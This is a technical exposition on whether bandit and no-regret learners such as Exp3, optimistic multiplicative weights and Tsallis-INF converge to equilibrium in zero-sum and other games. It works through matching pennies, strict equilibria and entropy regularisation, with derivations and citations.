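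The same calculation works for other zero-sum games whose interior equilibrium lies above the floor. The equilibrium then corresponds to slightly more extreme weights, which produce the equilibrium strategies once the uniform distribution is mixed in. The strategies also cannot settle at the equilibrium of matching pennies in any run, because one player wins 1 in every round, and that player's log-odds of heads, computed from the weights alone, change by at least γ/K.

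Over 10,000 rounds, the original rule moves less far from equilibrium than the loss version. D rises by about 0.10 on average, which corresponds to a duality gap between 0.21 and 0.31, compared with a rise of 0.35 for the loss version. The difference arises because the original rule's learning rate is 0.0045 instead of 0.0083, and the floor has almost no effect.

Exp3-IX uses implicit exploration, which biases loss estimates downward and so makes a rare action look better than it is. Over a cycle, this pulls the strategies back towards the centre. With the standard setting γ = η/2, the pull is of order η², like the push from the noise. In matching pennies, the two balance at a duality gap between about 0.35 and 0.58, depending on the point in the cycle. The estimate suggests that Exp3-IX players with fixed parameters hover far from the equilibrium but do not drift on to the corners. Since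 push and pull both scale with η², a smaller learning rate makes the players take longer to reach this range but does not bring them closer to equilibrium.

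## Whether low regret itself rules out convergence

With a fixed learning rate, two Exp3 players never converge in matching pennies, because every round moves at least one player's strategy by at least a fixed amount. A player who does not know how long the game will last lowers the rate over time, which also shrinks the movement in each round. Muthukumar and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a falling rate, or a cleverer no-regret rule, would make play converge. They trace the problem to the regret guarantee itself. A rule with the best possible regret has to react to small imbalances in the opponent's play, and an opponent who chooses moves by tossing a fair coin keeps producing such imbalances.

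### The 2020 theorem

Their theorem concerns two players with two actions each, in a game whose only equilibrium has both of them randomising. Matching pennies is such a game, but the game need not be zero-sum. Both players have full-information feedback against the sampled action, so neither sees the other's probabilities. Each player's rule must meet three conditions:

- Its regret after t rounds is at most of order √t whatever the opponent does, which is the smallest order any rule can guarantee.
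- It is mean-based. The strategy in round t depends only on t and on how often the opponent has shown heads so far, and not on the order of the opponent's coins or on the player's own.
- It is monotonic. In any given round, a higher frequency of heads can move the strategy in only one direction, though that direction may differ between rounds.

Multiplicative weights meets all three conditions if the player applies a learning rate of order 1/√t to its total payoffs, and so do other members of the "follow the regularised leader" family. The theorem states that if both players use rules of this kind, not necessarily the same one, the probability that their strategies converge to the equilibrium is less than 1. It does not estimate how far or how often the strategies stray from the equilibrium.

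The proof first shows that low regret forces a player to respond to long runs. Suppose the column player tosses a fair coin for 9,705 rounds and then shows heads 295 times in a row. During the fair tosses, the row player's expected loss is the same whatever it plays. During the run of heads, a row player who keeps x at 0.4 or above loses at least 118 on average, while one who always showed tails would lose nothing. Multiplicative weights guarantees a regret of at most 117.7 over 10,000 rounds, so its x must fall below 0.4 at some point in the run. In general, a regret bound of order √t forces a player to move by a fixed distance once a run reaches some multiple of √t. Such a run changes the opponent's frequency of heads by only about 1/√t.

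Fair coins can produce a surplus this large by chance. The run above has about 148 more heads than half the rounds, which is three standard deviations for 10,000 fair tosses and happens about once in 600 games. This probability is low because the surplus comes from the worst-case bound, but it does not shrink as the game gets longer. Real rules react to much smaller surpluses. With the rate tuned for 10,000 rounds, about 0.0118, multiplicative weights lowers x from 0.5 to 0.24 when heads lead tails by 100, which is only one standard deviation.

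The other two conditions link the run to the lucky surplus. A mean-based player responds only to the count, so it cannot tell the run from the surplus. A monotonic player responds to a larger surplus at least as strongly as to a smaller one. So x keeps leaving 1/2, with a probability that does not go to zero, even if the column player has settled permanently at 1/2. The row player would have no reason to move if it could see the column player's probabilities.

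For two learners, Muthukumar and colleagues argue by contradiction. If both strategies converged with probability 1, the column player's probability of heads would approach 1/2. Its frequency of heads would still differ from its average probability of heads by amounts of order 1/√t. Since both players have low regret, that average probability stays within order 1/√t of 1/2. The frequency therefore exceeds 1/2 by any chosen multiple of 1/√t with positive probability, so the row player has to react, which contradicts convergence.

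This part of the proof is weaker than the rest. The 2020 paper states that the average probability stays within C/√t of 1/2, for a fixed C, in every run. This cannot be true, because if the row player happened to draw tails every time, the column player's strategy would move to tails and stay there. The bound can hold with high probability, but then the random fluctuations in the average are as large as the surplus the proof relies on, and the proof does not rule out that the two cancel. The result for an opponent fixed at equilibrium does not depend on this step.

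Muthukumar and colleagues also loosen the conditions. A rule may give extra weight to a fixed number of recent rounds. It may also adapt its learning rate to the data, as long as its strategy is always at least as far from equilibrium as that of some rule that meets the conditions. They conjecture that monotonicity is unnecessary. They prove this when the opponent is fixed at equilibrium, and for two learners if the opponent's total number of heads is roughly as unpredictable as a sum of independent tosses. They leave open the case of rules that do not depend on an average of past play.

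### Exp3 with a falling learning rate

Exp3 is not mean-based, because its loss estimates depend on its own draws. Two row players who have faced the same coins can therefore hold different strategies. The 2023 paper by Cai and colleagues lists the theorem under bandit feedback, but the players in the theorem receive more information than Exp3 does.

The same mechanism still operates, and for one learner the calculation is short. Let the row player run the loss version of Exp3 with the falling rate ηₜ = √(ln 2/(2t)), applied to its total estimated losses, while the column player tosses a fair coin in every round. Write S for the total estimated loss of heads minus that of tails, so the row player's log-odds of heads are a = −ηₜS. In each round S rises by 1/x with probability x/2 and falls by 1/(1 − x) with probability (1 − x)/2. The average change is zero, and the average squared change is

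(x/2)(1/x²) + ((1 − x)/2)(1/(1 − x)²) = 1/(2x(1 − x)),

which is never less than 2. The changes in different rounds are uncorrelated, so after t rounds the variance of S is at least 2t. The variance of a is therefore at least

ηₜ² × 2t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The learning rate falls just fast enough to stop the variance from growing, but not fast enough to shrink it. The standard deviation of the log-odds is 0.83, and log-odds one standard deviation from zero put x at about 0.3 or 0.7.

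Rare, extreme excursions do not explain the large variance if we treat S as a continuous random motion. The long-run density of x is then proportional to exp(4H(x)), where H(x) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability x (1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome). By this formula, x lies below 0.3 or above 0.7 in about 30% of rounds, however late in the game.

This is not a proof for two learners. A column player who is also learning stops tossing fair coins, and its reactions might cancel the surplus. The summed KL divergence D suggests that they do not. In round t the noise adds ηₜ²/2 to D on average, which is 0.173/t. Applying a lower rate to all the past losses takes away

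[a(x − 1/2) + b(y − 1/2)]/(2t),

where b is the column player's log-odds. As long as x and y both lie between 0.3 and 0.7, this is at most 0.170/t. D therefore gains at least 0.003/t per round on average, apart from corrections whose total over the whole game is finite. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, and the accumulated luck of the draws grows more slowly than that sum. If both players stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for ever, D would grow without limit, but within that range it cannot exceed 0.18. So at least one of them has to leave the range again and again.

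That argument is a sketch for one game and one version of Exp3. It is consistent with the rock-paper-scissors simulation by O'Donoghue and colleagues, which also used a decreasing learning rate.

### Optimistic updates

Optimism is a small change to multiplicative weights that reverses the outward drift. The player counts the most recent loss twice, as a guess at the next one. Grand-Clément (2024), in *On the convergence of learning dynamics in games*, writes the rule as

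xᵢ(t) is proportional to exp(−η[ℓᵢ(1) + … + ℓᵢ(t−1) + ℓᵢ(t−1)]).

When players see each other's mixed strategies in matching pennies, each round of optimistic multiplicative weights multiplies the distance to a nearby equilibrium by about 1 − η²/8, compared with 1 + η²/8 under ordinary multiplicative weights. With η = 0.5, one cycle around the equilibrium takes 24 rounds and cuts the distance by more than half. Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved in 2018 that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues added a rate in 2021. They showed that the duality gap after T rounds is at most of order C exp(−T/C), where C depends on the game and grows exponentially in 1/δ, and δ is the smallest positive equilibrium probability.

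That dependence on the game is real. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...*, describe a family of games from their paper of the year before, in which the row player loses the following amounts:

| Row player's loss | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

For δ = 0.01, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 0.990 at equilibrium, and the column player chooses column 1 with probability 0.495. The column player first moves quickly to column 2, and the row player moves to row 1. Column 1 then becomes better, but only by about 0.01 per round, so the column player drifts back very slowly. Meanwhile, row 1 builds up a large lead over row 2 in the row player's total losses. When the column player finally passes 0.495, row 2 becomes better, but the row player doesn't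 react until row 2 has made up the whole lead. By then the column player has gone far past equilibrium, and the duality gap is large.

This happens after roughly 1/δ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, and the large gap lasts for about another 1/δ rounds. Play converges in each of these games, but it can be delayed past any given round by making δ small enough. So no single bound that tends to zero can cover all 2 × 2 games. Optimistic gradient descent responds only to recent losses, and its last-iterate gap is of order T^(−1/2) in every game, with a constant that depends only on the size of the game.

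Optimism does not produce convergence when players see only sampled actions. In the paper's simulations of matching pennies, with a rate of 1/√t, optimistic multiplicative weights quickly came close to equilibrium when the players saw each other's probabilities. When they saw only each other's coins, it was rarely near equilibrium over 10⁸ rounds. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that in this case it cannot converge with probability 1. The earlier argument still applies because optimism only counts the latest coin twice, which changes the opponent's frequency of heads by about 1/t, a negligible amount next to the chance deviations of order 1/√t.

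*No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2022) explains the failure differently. Optimism works because consecutive losses are similar, but under noise they are similar only on average. In matching pennies, the optimistic rule reduces a² + b² by a fraction of about η²/4 each round, while the noise from sampled coins adds about 2η². These balance when a² + b² = 8, for instance when both players choose one side with probability 0.88. The approximation is poor that far from the centre, but η cancels from the balance, so a smaller learning rate does not bring the players closer to the centre.

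### Swap regret and impossibility results for general games

Swap regret is a stricter standard than ordinary regret. It compares a player's earnings with what it would have earned by replacing each action with another of its choice, for example by playing paper whenever it had played rock and leaving its other moves unchanged. In 2024, Renato Paes Leme, Georgios Piliouras and Jon Schneider proved in *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play* that low swap regret can be enough for convergence. Their theorem covers almost all symmetric zero-sum games, in which the two players have the same actions and interchangeable roles, as in rock-paper-scissors. If both players start alike and run the same no-swap-regret rule, they are close to equilibrium in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

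When neither player in a zero-sum game has swap regret, the opponent's average strategy over the rounds in which a player chose a given action must be close to an equilibrium strategy. If the equilibrium is unique, this average is the same whichever action the player chose, so the two players' strategies are uncorrelated across rounds. Two identical players have the same strategy in every round, so that strategy is uncorrelated with itself and therefore cannot vary.

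The theorem does not cover matching pennies, which is not symmetric because one player wants to match and the other does not. With only two actions, replacing every heads with tails is the same as always showing tails, so ordinary low regret already implies low swap regret. The four-round cycle used earlier to separate average-iterate from last-iterate convergence therefore has almost no swap regret. The two players' deviations are uncorrelated, as the argument requires, but the players never have the same strategy and both keep changing theirs. The theorem does not cover two Exp3 players in rock-paper-scissors either, because their separate random draws give them different strategies after the first few rounds.

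Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 impossibility theorem for uncoupled dynamics cannot extend to zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, because optimistic multiplicative weights is uncoupled and converges in those games.

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves a different result, about continuous deterministic rules that map the current pair of strategies to the next. In some games, no such rule converges to the set of equilibria from every starting point, even if the players know all the payoffs. The topological proof uses a game whose equilibria form a closed loop, because a continuous rule cannot draw a strategy space without holes onto a loop. In a zero-sum game the equilibria form a convex set, which has no hole, so this obstruction does not arise. Neither theorem explains why Exp3 fails to converge in matching pennies.

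### Whether one rule can have both guarantees

With exact feedback, a rule can have regret of order √T against any opponent and also converge when every player uses it. The accelerated optimistic gradient method in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games* (Cai and Zheng, 2023) does both, with a last-iterate rate of 1/T, in a class of games that includes all zero-sum matrix games. Under bandit feedback, *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, 2021) gives a method whose regret and convergence rate are both of the best possible order, up to logarithmic factors, in strongly monotone games, which do not include matrix games.

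Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, come closer to the case of matrix games and describe their algorithm as both convergent and no-regret. But their players observe the exact cost of the strategies they play, which in matching pennies would mean seeing the expected loss L(x, y) rather than the result of one pair of coins. They extend some of their results to noisy observations, but do not list among these the result for linear costs, which is the case of matrix games. Their regret bound of order T^(1/4) in general monotone games is lower than any rule can guarantee against an arbitrary opponent, so it can only apply to play among learners who use the algorithm.

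The clearest evidence of a conflict between low regret and convergence comes from Hsieh and colleagues. Their players choose any real numbers instead of probabilities and see the gradients of their payoffs with added noise. One algorithm, OG+, converges to equilibrium with probability 1 when everyone uses it, but it gives later feedback less weight, and an adversary can exploit this to cause large regret. A variant called OptDA+ weights all feedback equally and can keep regret of order √t against any opponent whose feedback is bounded. Hsieh and colleagues do not know whether OptDA+ converges under this kind of noise.

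A parameter q between 0 and 1/4 controls how far OptDA+ looks ahead. Against an adversary, its regret is at most of order T^(1/2 + q). In self-play, the sum of the squared gradients over T rounds, which measures distance from equilibrium, is at most of order T^(1 − q). At q = 0 the regret bound is the best possible, but the bound on the sum is of order T, which does not rule out gradients that stay the same size. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether this trade-off is inherent or comes from the design of the algorithm.

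Muthukumar's mechanism has the same threshold. A regret bound of order t^r forces a reaction only to runs of length t^r, and if r exceeds 1/2, fair coins almost never produce a surplus that large. A player who accepts slightly worse regret can therefore ignore the noise. For example, the usual analysis gives regret of order t^0.7 for multiplicative weights with learning rate t^(−0.7), applied to total payoffs. Against a fair-coin opponent, heads lead or trail tails by about √t, so the log-odds are of order t^(−0.2), which tends to zero. If both players learn, the calculation with D gives the same rate of convergence near the equilibrium of matching pennies. The noise adds a multiple of t^(−1.4) to D each round and the falling learning rate removes about 1.4D/t, so D declines as t^(−0.4).

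Muthukumar and colleagues also simulated this rate, again for 10⁸ rounds, and still saw oscillations, though much smaller ones. They treat this as preliminary evidence that higher regret does not help convergence. But a distance that shrinks as t^(−0.2) halves only when the number of rounds grows 32-fold, so on a plot it is hard to distinguish from permanent oscillation. They leave the general question open but note that their techniques imply "the lower the regret, the slower the rate of convergence".

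Rules designed to converge tend to lose the guarantee of low regret. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) studies a method in which each player computes a near-best reply to the opponent's current strategy and then updates against the opponent's near-best reply. The method converges, but its regret can grow in proportion to T, even with exact feedback.

The algorithm of Hait and colleagues, whose players see each other's actions, has the best possible last-iterate convergence rate in t, but it changes strategy only about log t times in t rounds. It must therefore keep the same strategy for some stretch of at least about t/log t rounds. In matching pennies, an opponent can show whichever side of the coin is worse for that strategy during the stretch and toss a fair coin in all other rounds. The player's regret is then at least half the length of the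 stretch, which is far more than √t.

The newest result for players who see only their own payoffs is a 2026 algorithm by Fiegel and colleagues, a regularised rule with a learning rate of order t^(−3/4). If both players run it, its gap in every round is of order t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Summing those gaps bounds the players' combined expected regret in self-play at about t^(3/4), but the theorem gives no guarantee against other opponents.

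The 2026 papers on last-iterate convergence leave open whether low regret itself rules out convergence in matrix games with sampled actions. None of them gives a rule that keeps regret of order √t against every opponent and also converges in self-play. The 2020 theorem excludes such a rule only among those that respond to an average of the opponent's past play.

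## Games in which the learners do settle

In every zero-sum game discussed so far, at least one player has to randomise at equilibrium, but in many games neither player has to. An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by switching to any other action while the opponent's strategy stays the same. A strict equilibrium is always pure, since a player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions it mixes. In a zero-sum game it is also the only equilibrium, because any other equilibrium strategy would have to do equally well against the opponent's equilibrium action, which strictness rules out.

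### A game in which one action stays better

Suppose we change the losses in matching pennies as follows:

| Row player's loss | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Row shows tails | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Both players showing heads is a strict equilibrium. A row player who switched to tails would lose 0.75 instead of 0.50, and a column player who switched would win 0.25 instead of 0.50.

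For the row player, heads is better than tails by 0.75 − 0.5y on average, which is at least 0.25 whatever the column player does. For the column player, heads is better by 0.5x − 0.25, which is positive whenever x is above 1/2. In matching pennies, heads is better by 1 − 2y for the row player and 2x − 1 for the column player. Both differences change sign when the opponent's probability crosses 1/2, so play circles the centre.

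Let both players run the original Exp3, whose learning rate and exploration floor are both γ/2 with two actions. Let a and b be the log-odds of heads given by the weights alone. On average they change in each round by

change in a = (γ/2)(0.75 − 0.5y),  change in b = (γ/2)(0.5x − 0.25).

On average, a rises by at least γ/8 per round. The floor prevents any single step from exceeding 1, so the noise grows more slowly than the drift, and a rises without limit with probability 1. This takes x to 1 − γ/2, the highest value that forced exploration allows. Once x stays above 3/4, b rises by at least γ/16 per round on average, and y also goes to 1 − γ/2.

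With γ = 0.009, the value tuned for 10,000 rounds, the drift alone raises a to about 13 and b to about 10. The weights then give tails a probability below 0.0001, and each player shows tails about once every 220 rounds, almost always because of forced exploration. The duality gap ends near 0.002.

The loss version has no floor, and with a fixed rate it settles less completely. Near the equilibrium, the row player shows heads and loses 0.5 in almost every round, which lowers a by 0.5η each time. Only an occasional tails raises a, by 0.75η/(1 − x). Because a keeps falling while the player shows only heads, tails must eventually come up again, and the probability of tails keeps climbing back to the order of η. If the rate falls over time, so does this level.

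Players who see the payoff of every action against the opponent's sampled action can settle completely. For exponential weights with fixed learning rates, *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* proves that, with probability 1, either the players eventually play a given strict equilibrium in every round or the probability that they play it tends to zero. In the game above, they eventually show heads in every round.

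When γ is small, the drift argument covers every 2 × 2 zero-sum game with a strict equilibrium, because at least one player has a dominant action. Suppose the equilibrium is the top-left entry. Then the entry to its right is smaller and the entry below it is larger. If the bottom-right entry is larger than the top-right one, the row player always loses less with row 1. Otherwise the bottom-right entry is smaller than the bottom-left one, and the column player always wins more with column 1.

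Larger games need not have a dominant action, but the KL divergence from equilibrium, D, still falls when we remove the noise and make the steps small. As in the earlier derivation, D changes at the rate M(P*, Q) − M(P, Q*), which is zero if the equilibrium is interior. For a strict equilibrium, let Δᵢ be the extra loss from row i against the column player's equilibrium action, and let Δ′ⱼ be what the column player gives up by playing column j against the row player's equilibrium action. Then

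dD/ds = −(Σᵢ PᵢΔᵢ + Σⱼ QⱼΔ′ⱼ).

This is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, so play converges from any starting point that gives every action positive probability.

### Tsallis-INF

Tsallis-INF, a bandit rule that Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin designed for a single learner, has a proven convergence rate in games of this kind. Shinji Ito, Haipeng Luo, Taira Tsuchiya and Yue Wu analyse two players who both run it in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*. The rule keeps Exp3's importance-weighted estimates but uses a different regulariser. In round t the player chooses the probabilities xᵢ that minimise

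Σᵢ xᵢL̂ᵢ − (2/ηₜ) Σᵢ √xᵢ,  with ηₜ = 1/(2√t),

where L̂ᵢ is the total estimated loss of action i. Exp3 with a falling rate minimises the same expression with (1/ηₜ) Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ as its second term.

The square roots make the player abandon bad actions more slowly. If an action's total estimated loss is G above a clear leader's, Tsallis-INF plays it with probability about 1/(1 + ηₜG)², whereas Exp3 plays it with probability about exp(−ηₜG). An action whose expected loss is Δ higher per round has G ≈ Δt, so its probability is about 4/(Δ²t). Over T rounds the player chooses it about 4 ln T/Δ² times and loses an extra Δ each time, so the regret is of order (ln T)/Δ. In the game above, where Δ is 0.25 near the equilibrium, the probability of tails after 10,000 rounds is about 0.0055. This is close to Exp3's floor of 0.0045, but it keeps falling.

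That estimate ignores noise, but the theorem has the same form. Let ω be the sum of 1/Δᵢ over the row player's other actions, and ω′ the same sum for the column player. If the only equilibrium is pure, each player's expected regret is at most of order (ω + ω′) log T. The 2025 paper also proves that, for any set of gaps, there is a game in which no algorithm with reliably low regret can improve on this order, even if it controls both players.

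In a general zero-sum game the bound has an extra term, √(T(|I| + |J| − 2)). Here |I| and |J| are the numbers of actions the two players play with positive probability (their supports) in the equilibrium with the largest support. The term is zero if that equilibrium is pure. In matching pennies it is √(2T), which is no better than the usual √T order.

The last-iterate result comes from a term that regret proofs usually drop. For the row player, the proof bounds

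(expected regret against P*) + 2√T × (expected distance from P* to the next strategy),

and the column player has a matching bound. The distance here is the one that belongs to the square-root regulariser. When we add the two players' bounds, the regrets against the equilibrium strategies sum to Σₜ [M(Pₜ, Q*) − M(P*, Qₜ)], which is never negative. The distances must therefore be at most of order (ω + ω′) log T/√T. Since the distance is at least half the square root of the total difference in probabilities, it follows that for every t

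expected value of √gap(Pₜ, Qₜ) ≤ a constant × (ω + ω′) log t/√t.

By Markov's inequality, the gap in round t is at most of order (log t)²/t with any fixed probability below 1. The guarantee for the expected gap is weaker, of order (log t)/√t, because a few runs may still be far from equilibrium.

Hait and colleagues object that the constants can be arbitrarily large. If one action is worse than the equilibrium action by only 0.001, ω is at least 1,000, and the bound is uninformative for at least a million rounds. Part of this delay is unavoidable, because distinguishing two noisy payoffs whose means differ by 0.001 takes about a million samples. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) reports that Tsallis-INF failed to identify the pure equilibrium in simulations of 2 × 2 games when the gaps were small.

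A pure equilibrium that is not strict brings another difficulty, which Hait and colleagues illustrate with this game, where ε is small and unknown:

| Row player's loss | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| Row 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

The top-left entry is an equilibrium. The pair of row 3 and column 3 has a duality gap of 2ε, but the players cannot learn this by playing it, because its loss is always 0. They have to try row 2 with column 3 or row 3 with column 2, each of which has a gap of 1 + ε. The Tsallis-INF result for pure equilibria does not apply, because row 3 does as well as row 1 against column 1.

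In a game with a strict equilibrium, a Tsallis-INF player is also protected against opponents who use a different rule. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, against any opponent, the player's total payoff over T rounds falls short of T times the value of the game by at most a multiple of log T. An opponent can mislead the learner by leaving its equilibrium action, but it gives up at least its smallest gap each time. The multiple depends on both players' gaps, and Ito and colleagues prove that some such dependence is necessary.

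Pure equilibria also help learners that don't use this regulariser. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) studies a rule that samples from a posterior distribution over possible matrices. The sum of the duality gaps over T rounds is of order √T if the equilibrium is unique, and of order log T if it is also pure.

### Strict equilibria in other games

A game that is not zero-sum can have more than one strict equilibrium. The game between the two drivers at the narrow bridge has two, and in each, one driver goes while the other stops. Giannou and colleagues, who proved that mixed equilibria cannot be both stable and attracting, also proved that strict equilibria are both, in games with any number of players. Play that starts close enough to a strict equilibrium therefore converges to it with probability as near 1 as desired.

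For bandit players who add each round's estimated payoffs to their totals at that round's learning rate ηₜ and explore with probability γₜ, the theorem requires small enough rates and

Σₜ ηₜ²/γₜ < ∞,  Σₜ ηₜγₜ < ∞.

The first condition limits the total noise and the second limits the total bias from exploration. A learning rate of t^(−0.7) with exploration of t^(−0.35) satisfies both. The usual learning rate of order 1/√t never satisfies the first, so the theorem does not cover Exp3 tuned for regret. That may be a limit of the proof. Boone and Mertikopoulos ran Exp3 with such a rate for 10,000 rounds and saw the same long-run behaviour as under full information, though it was slower and noisier. Simulations in *Accelerated regularized learning in finite N-person games* (2024) likewise show exponential weights approaching a strict equilibrium more slowly under bandit feedback.

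Convergence from any starting point needs more structure. In a potential game, whenever one player alone switches action, a single function of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Matching pennies has no such function. If the players take turns switching to the better side of the coin, each switch raises the switching player's payoff by 1, and four switches bring them back to where they started. The function would therefore have to be 4 higher at the same pair of actions.

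In 2017, Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, in *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games*, proved two results for Exp3-type players in generic potential games, those in which small changes to the payoffs neither create nor destroy equilibria. If the learning rate is proportional to t^(−β), with β above 0 and at most 1, and the exploration probability is constant, play converges with probability 1 to an approximate equilibrium. The error tends to zero as the exploration does. If exploration instead falls to zero, play converges to an exact equilibrium, provided that β is above 1/2 and

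ηₜ/γₜ² → 0,  Σₜ ηₜ²/γₜ < ∞,  (γₜ − γₜ₊₁)/ηₜ² → 0.

As printed, these conditions contradict each other. The last two make the sum of (γₜ − γₜ₊₁)/γₜ finite, but that sum is infinite for any sequence that falls to zero. The third condition probably should have ηₜ in place of ηₜ², which would allow choices such as a rate of t^(−0.8) with exploration of t^(−0.3). The result for constant exploration does not need these conditions.

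Convergence can also take too long to be useful. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) constructs two-player games with m actions per player in which multiplicative weights needs a number of rounds exponential in m log m to get near an equilibrium, even with full information. The delay arises because a previously favoured action has built up a lead in total payoff. The same kind of lead delays optimistic multiplicative weights in some zero-sum games.

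The smallest games can be analyzed completely. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) studies two players with interchangeable roles who see each other's mixed strategies and use the same fixed learning rate η. Let ε₁ be the payoff of action 1 minus that of action 2 when the opponent plays action 1, and let ε₂ be the same difference when the opponent plays action 2.

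- If ε₁ and ε₂ have the same sign, one action is dominant and both players converge to it exponentially fast, for any η.
- If ε₁ > 0 > ε₂, each player wants to match the other. Players who start on the same side of the mixed equilibrium converge to a pure one for any η. From opposite sides, they converge to a pure or the mixed equilibrium if η < 8/(|ε₁| + |ε₂|).
- If ε₁ < 0 < ε₂, each wants to do the opposite of the other. Players who start with different strategies converge to a pure equilibrium for any η, and players who start with identical strategies converge to the mixed one if η < 8/(|ε₁| + |ε₂|).

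(When one of the two is zero, play also converges, for any η.) The drivers belong to the last case, with ε₁ = −10 for going and ε₂ = 1. If they start identically and η is below 8/11, both end up going with probability 1/11. Two Exp3 drivers would soon differ because of their separate random draws, so this outcome has little relevance to them.

The threshold limits how far one update can overshoot the mixed equilibrium, where each player uses action 1 with probability p. When the players are identical and near this equilibrium, an update multiplies their distance from it by 1 − η(|ε₁| + |ε₂|)p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, this factor stays between −1 and 1 whenever η is below the threshold.

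These results don't cover matching pennies because its players have opposite aims. Wang and colleagues note that a symmetric 2 × 2 game always has a pure equilibrium. Every such game is also a potential game, so the constant-exploration theorem of Cohen and colleagues extends convergence to bandit players if ε₁ and ε₂ are both nonzero. With three actions, symmetry is no longer enough, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

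### Check the support first

Apart from exploration, two Exp3 players in a zero-sum game should settle on a strict equilibrium if the game has one. A strict equilibrium is an entry in the table of the row player's losses that is strictly the largest in its row and strictly the smallest in its column. Settling takes roughly 1/Δ² rounds, where Δ is the smallest gap between that entry and the others in its row and column.

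If the best candidate only ties for largest or smallest, the equilibrium is pure but not strict, and these results do not show whether the learners settle. If there is no candidate, at least one player has to randomise, and the size of the table does not predict what happens. For example, if matching pennies is given a third row in which the row player always loses 1, the row player soon almost stops using it. The two players are then back in the original game, where they never settle with a fixed learning rate.

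## Repairs that add regularisation to Exp3

In matching pennies, the incentives of two Exp3 players move them around the equilibrium, and the noise in their payoff estimates pushes them away from it. Nothing draws them back towards it, so regularisation adds a term to each player's payoff that favours even mixtures.

The usual regulariser is an entropy term of strength τ, which adds τ[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)] to the row player's loss and subtracts the same expression in y from the column player's win. The bracketed expression has its minimum of −0.69 at 1/2 and rises to 0 for a pure strategy, so a player who stops randomising gives up 0.69τ per round. Multiplicative weights already contains an entropy penalty, but that penalty counts only once against the total payoff of all past rounds, so it matters less as the game goes on. The added term applies in every round.

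### The pull in continuous time

The entropy term adds τ ln x to the row player's loss from heads and τ ln(1 − x) to its loss from tails. (It also adds τ to both, which makes no difference to the choice.) The difference between the two logarithms is the log-odds a, so the earlier equations for play without noise become

da/ds = −(2y − 1) − τa,  db/ds = (2x − 1) − τb.

Each player's log-odds now shrink towards zero at rate τ while the opponent's play pushes them around. Recall that D, the summed KL divergence from (1/2, 1/2), has slope x − 1/2 in a and y − 1/2 in b. The game's own terms cancel as before, which leaves

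dD/ds = −τ[a(x − 1/2) + b(y − 1/2)].

Since a is positive exactly when x is above 1/2, and b is positive exactly when y is above 1/2, the right side is negative everywhere except at the centre. The expression in brackets equals D + D′, where D′ is the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, so D falls at least as fast as exp(−τs). Near the centre, D and D′ are almost equal, so D falls like exp(−2τs). Players who start at (0.7, 0.5) with τ = 0.1 are about 0.06 from the centre after one lap. Without the entropy term they would return to (0.7, 0.5), consistent with the recurrence that Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved.

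The same calculation works in every zero-sum matrix game if we measure D from the equilibrium (P*, Q*) of the regularised game. Let gᵢ be the row player's expected loss from action i plus τ ln Pᵢ. Its KL divergence from P* changes at the rate Σᵢ(P*ᵢ − Pᵢ)gᵢ. At the regularised equilibrium all the gᵢ are equal, so subtracting their equilibrium values changes nothing. When we add the column player's matching expression, the payoff terms cancel because one player loses what the other wins. Only the logarithms remain, and they give

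dD/ds = −τ(D + D′).

There is no need to assume an interior equilibrium, because the slope of the entropy term is infinite at the boundary, which keeps the regularised equilibrium away from it. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) proves that this equilibrium is unique for every τ > 0 by showing that it minimises a strictly convex function built from KL divergences. For games in which players move several times, *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) uses a similar sum, weighting the divergence at each decision point by how likely the player's own equilibrium strategy is to lead there.

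### Bias against noise

The players converge to the equilibrium of the regularised game, which can differ from that of the original game. In matching pennies both equilibria are (1/2, 1/2). If instead the row player loses 1 when both show heads but only 1/2 when both show tails, the true equilibrium is x = y = 1/3. With τ = 0.1 the regularised equilibrium is about (0.303, 0.389), which has a duality gap of 0.043 in the original game. With τ = 0.01 the gap is about 0.005. In general the gap is at most τ(ln A + ln B) for players with A and B actions, so τ has to shrink for play to reach the true equilibrium.

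A smaller τ also means a weaker pull against the noise. In matching pennies, sampling raises D by about η²/2 per round under Exp3, and near the centre the entropy term removes about 2ητD. The two balance at

D ≈ η/(4τ).

The learning rate η must therefore fall faster than the regularisation strength τ. However, regularisation takes about 1/(ητ) rounds to erase an error, so if ητ falls faster than 1/t, the players never recover from their early errors.

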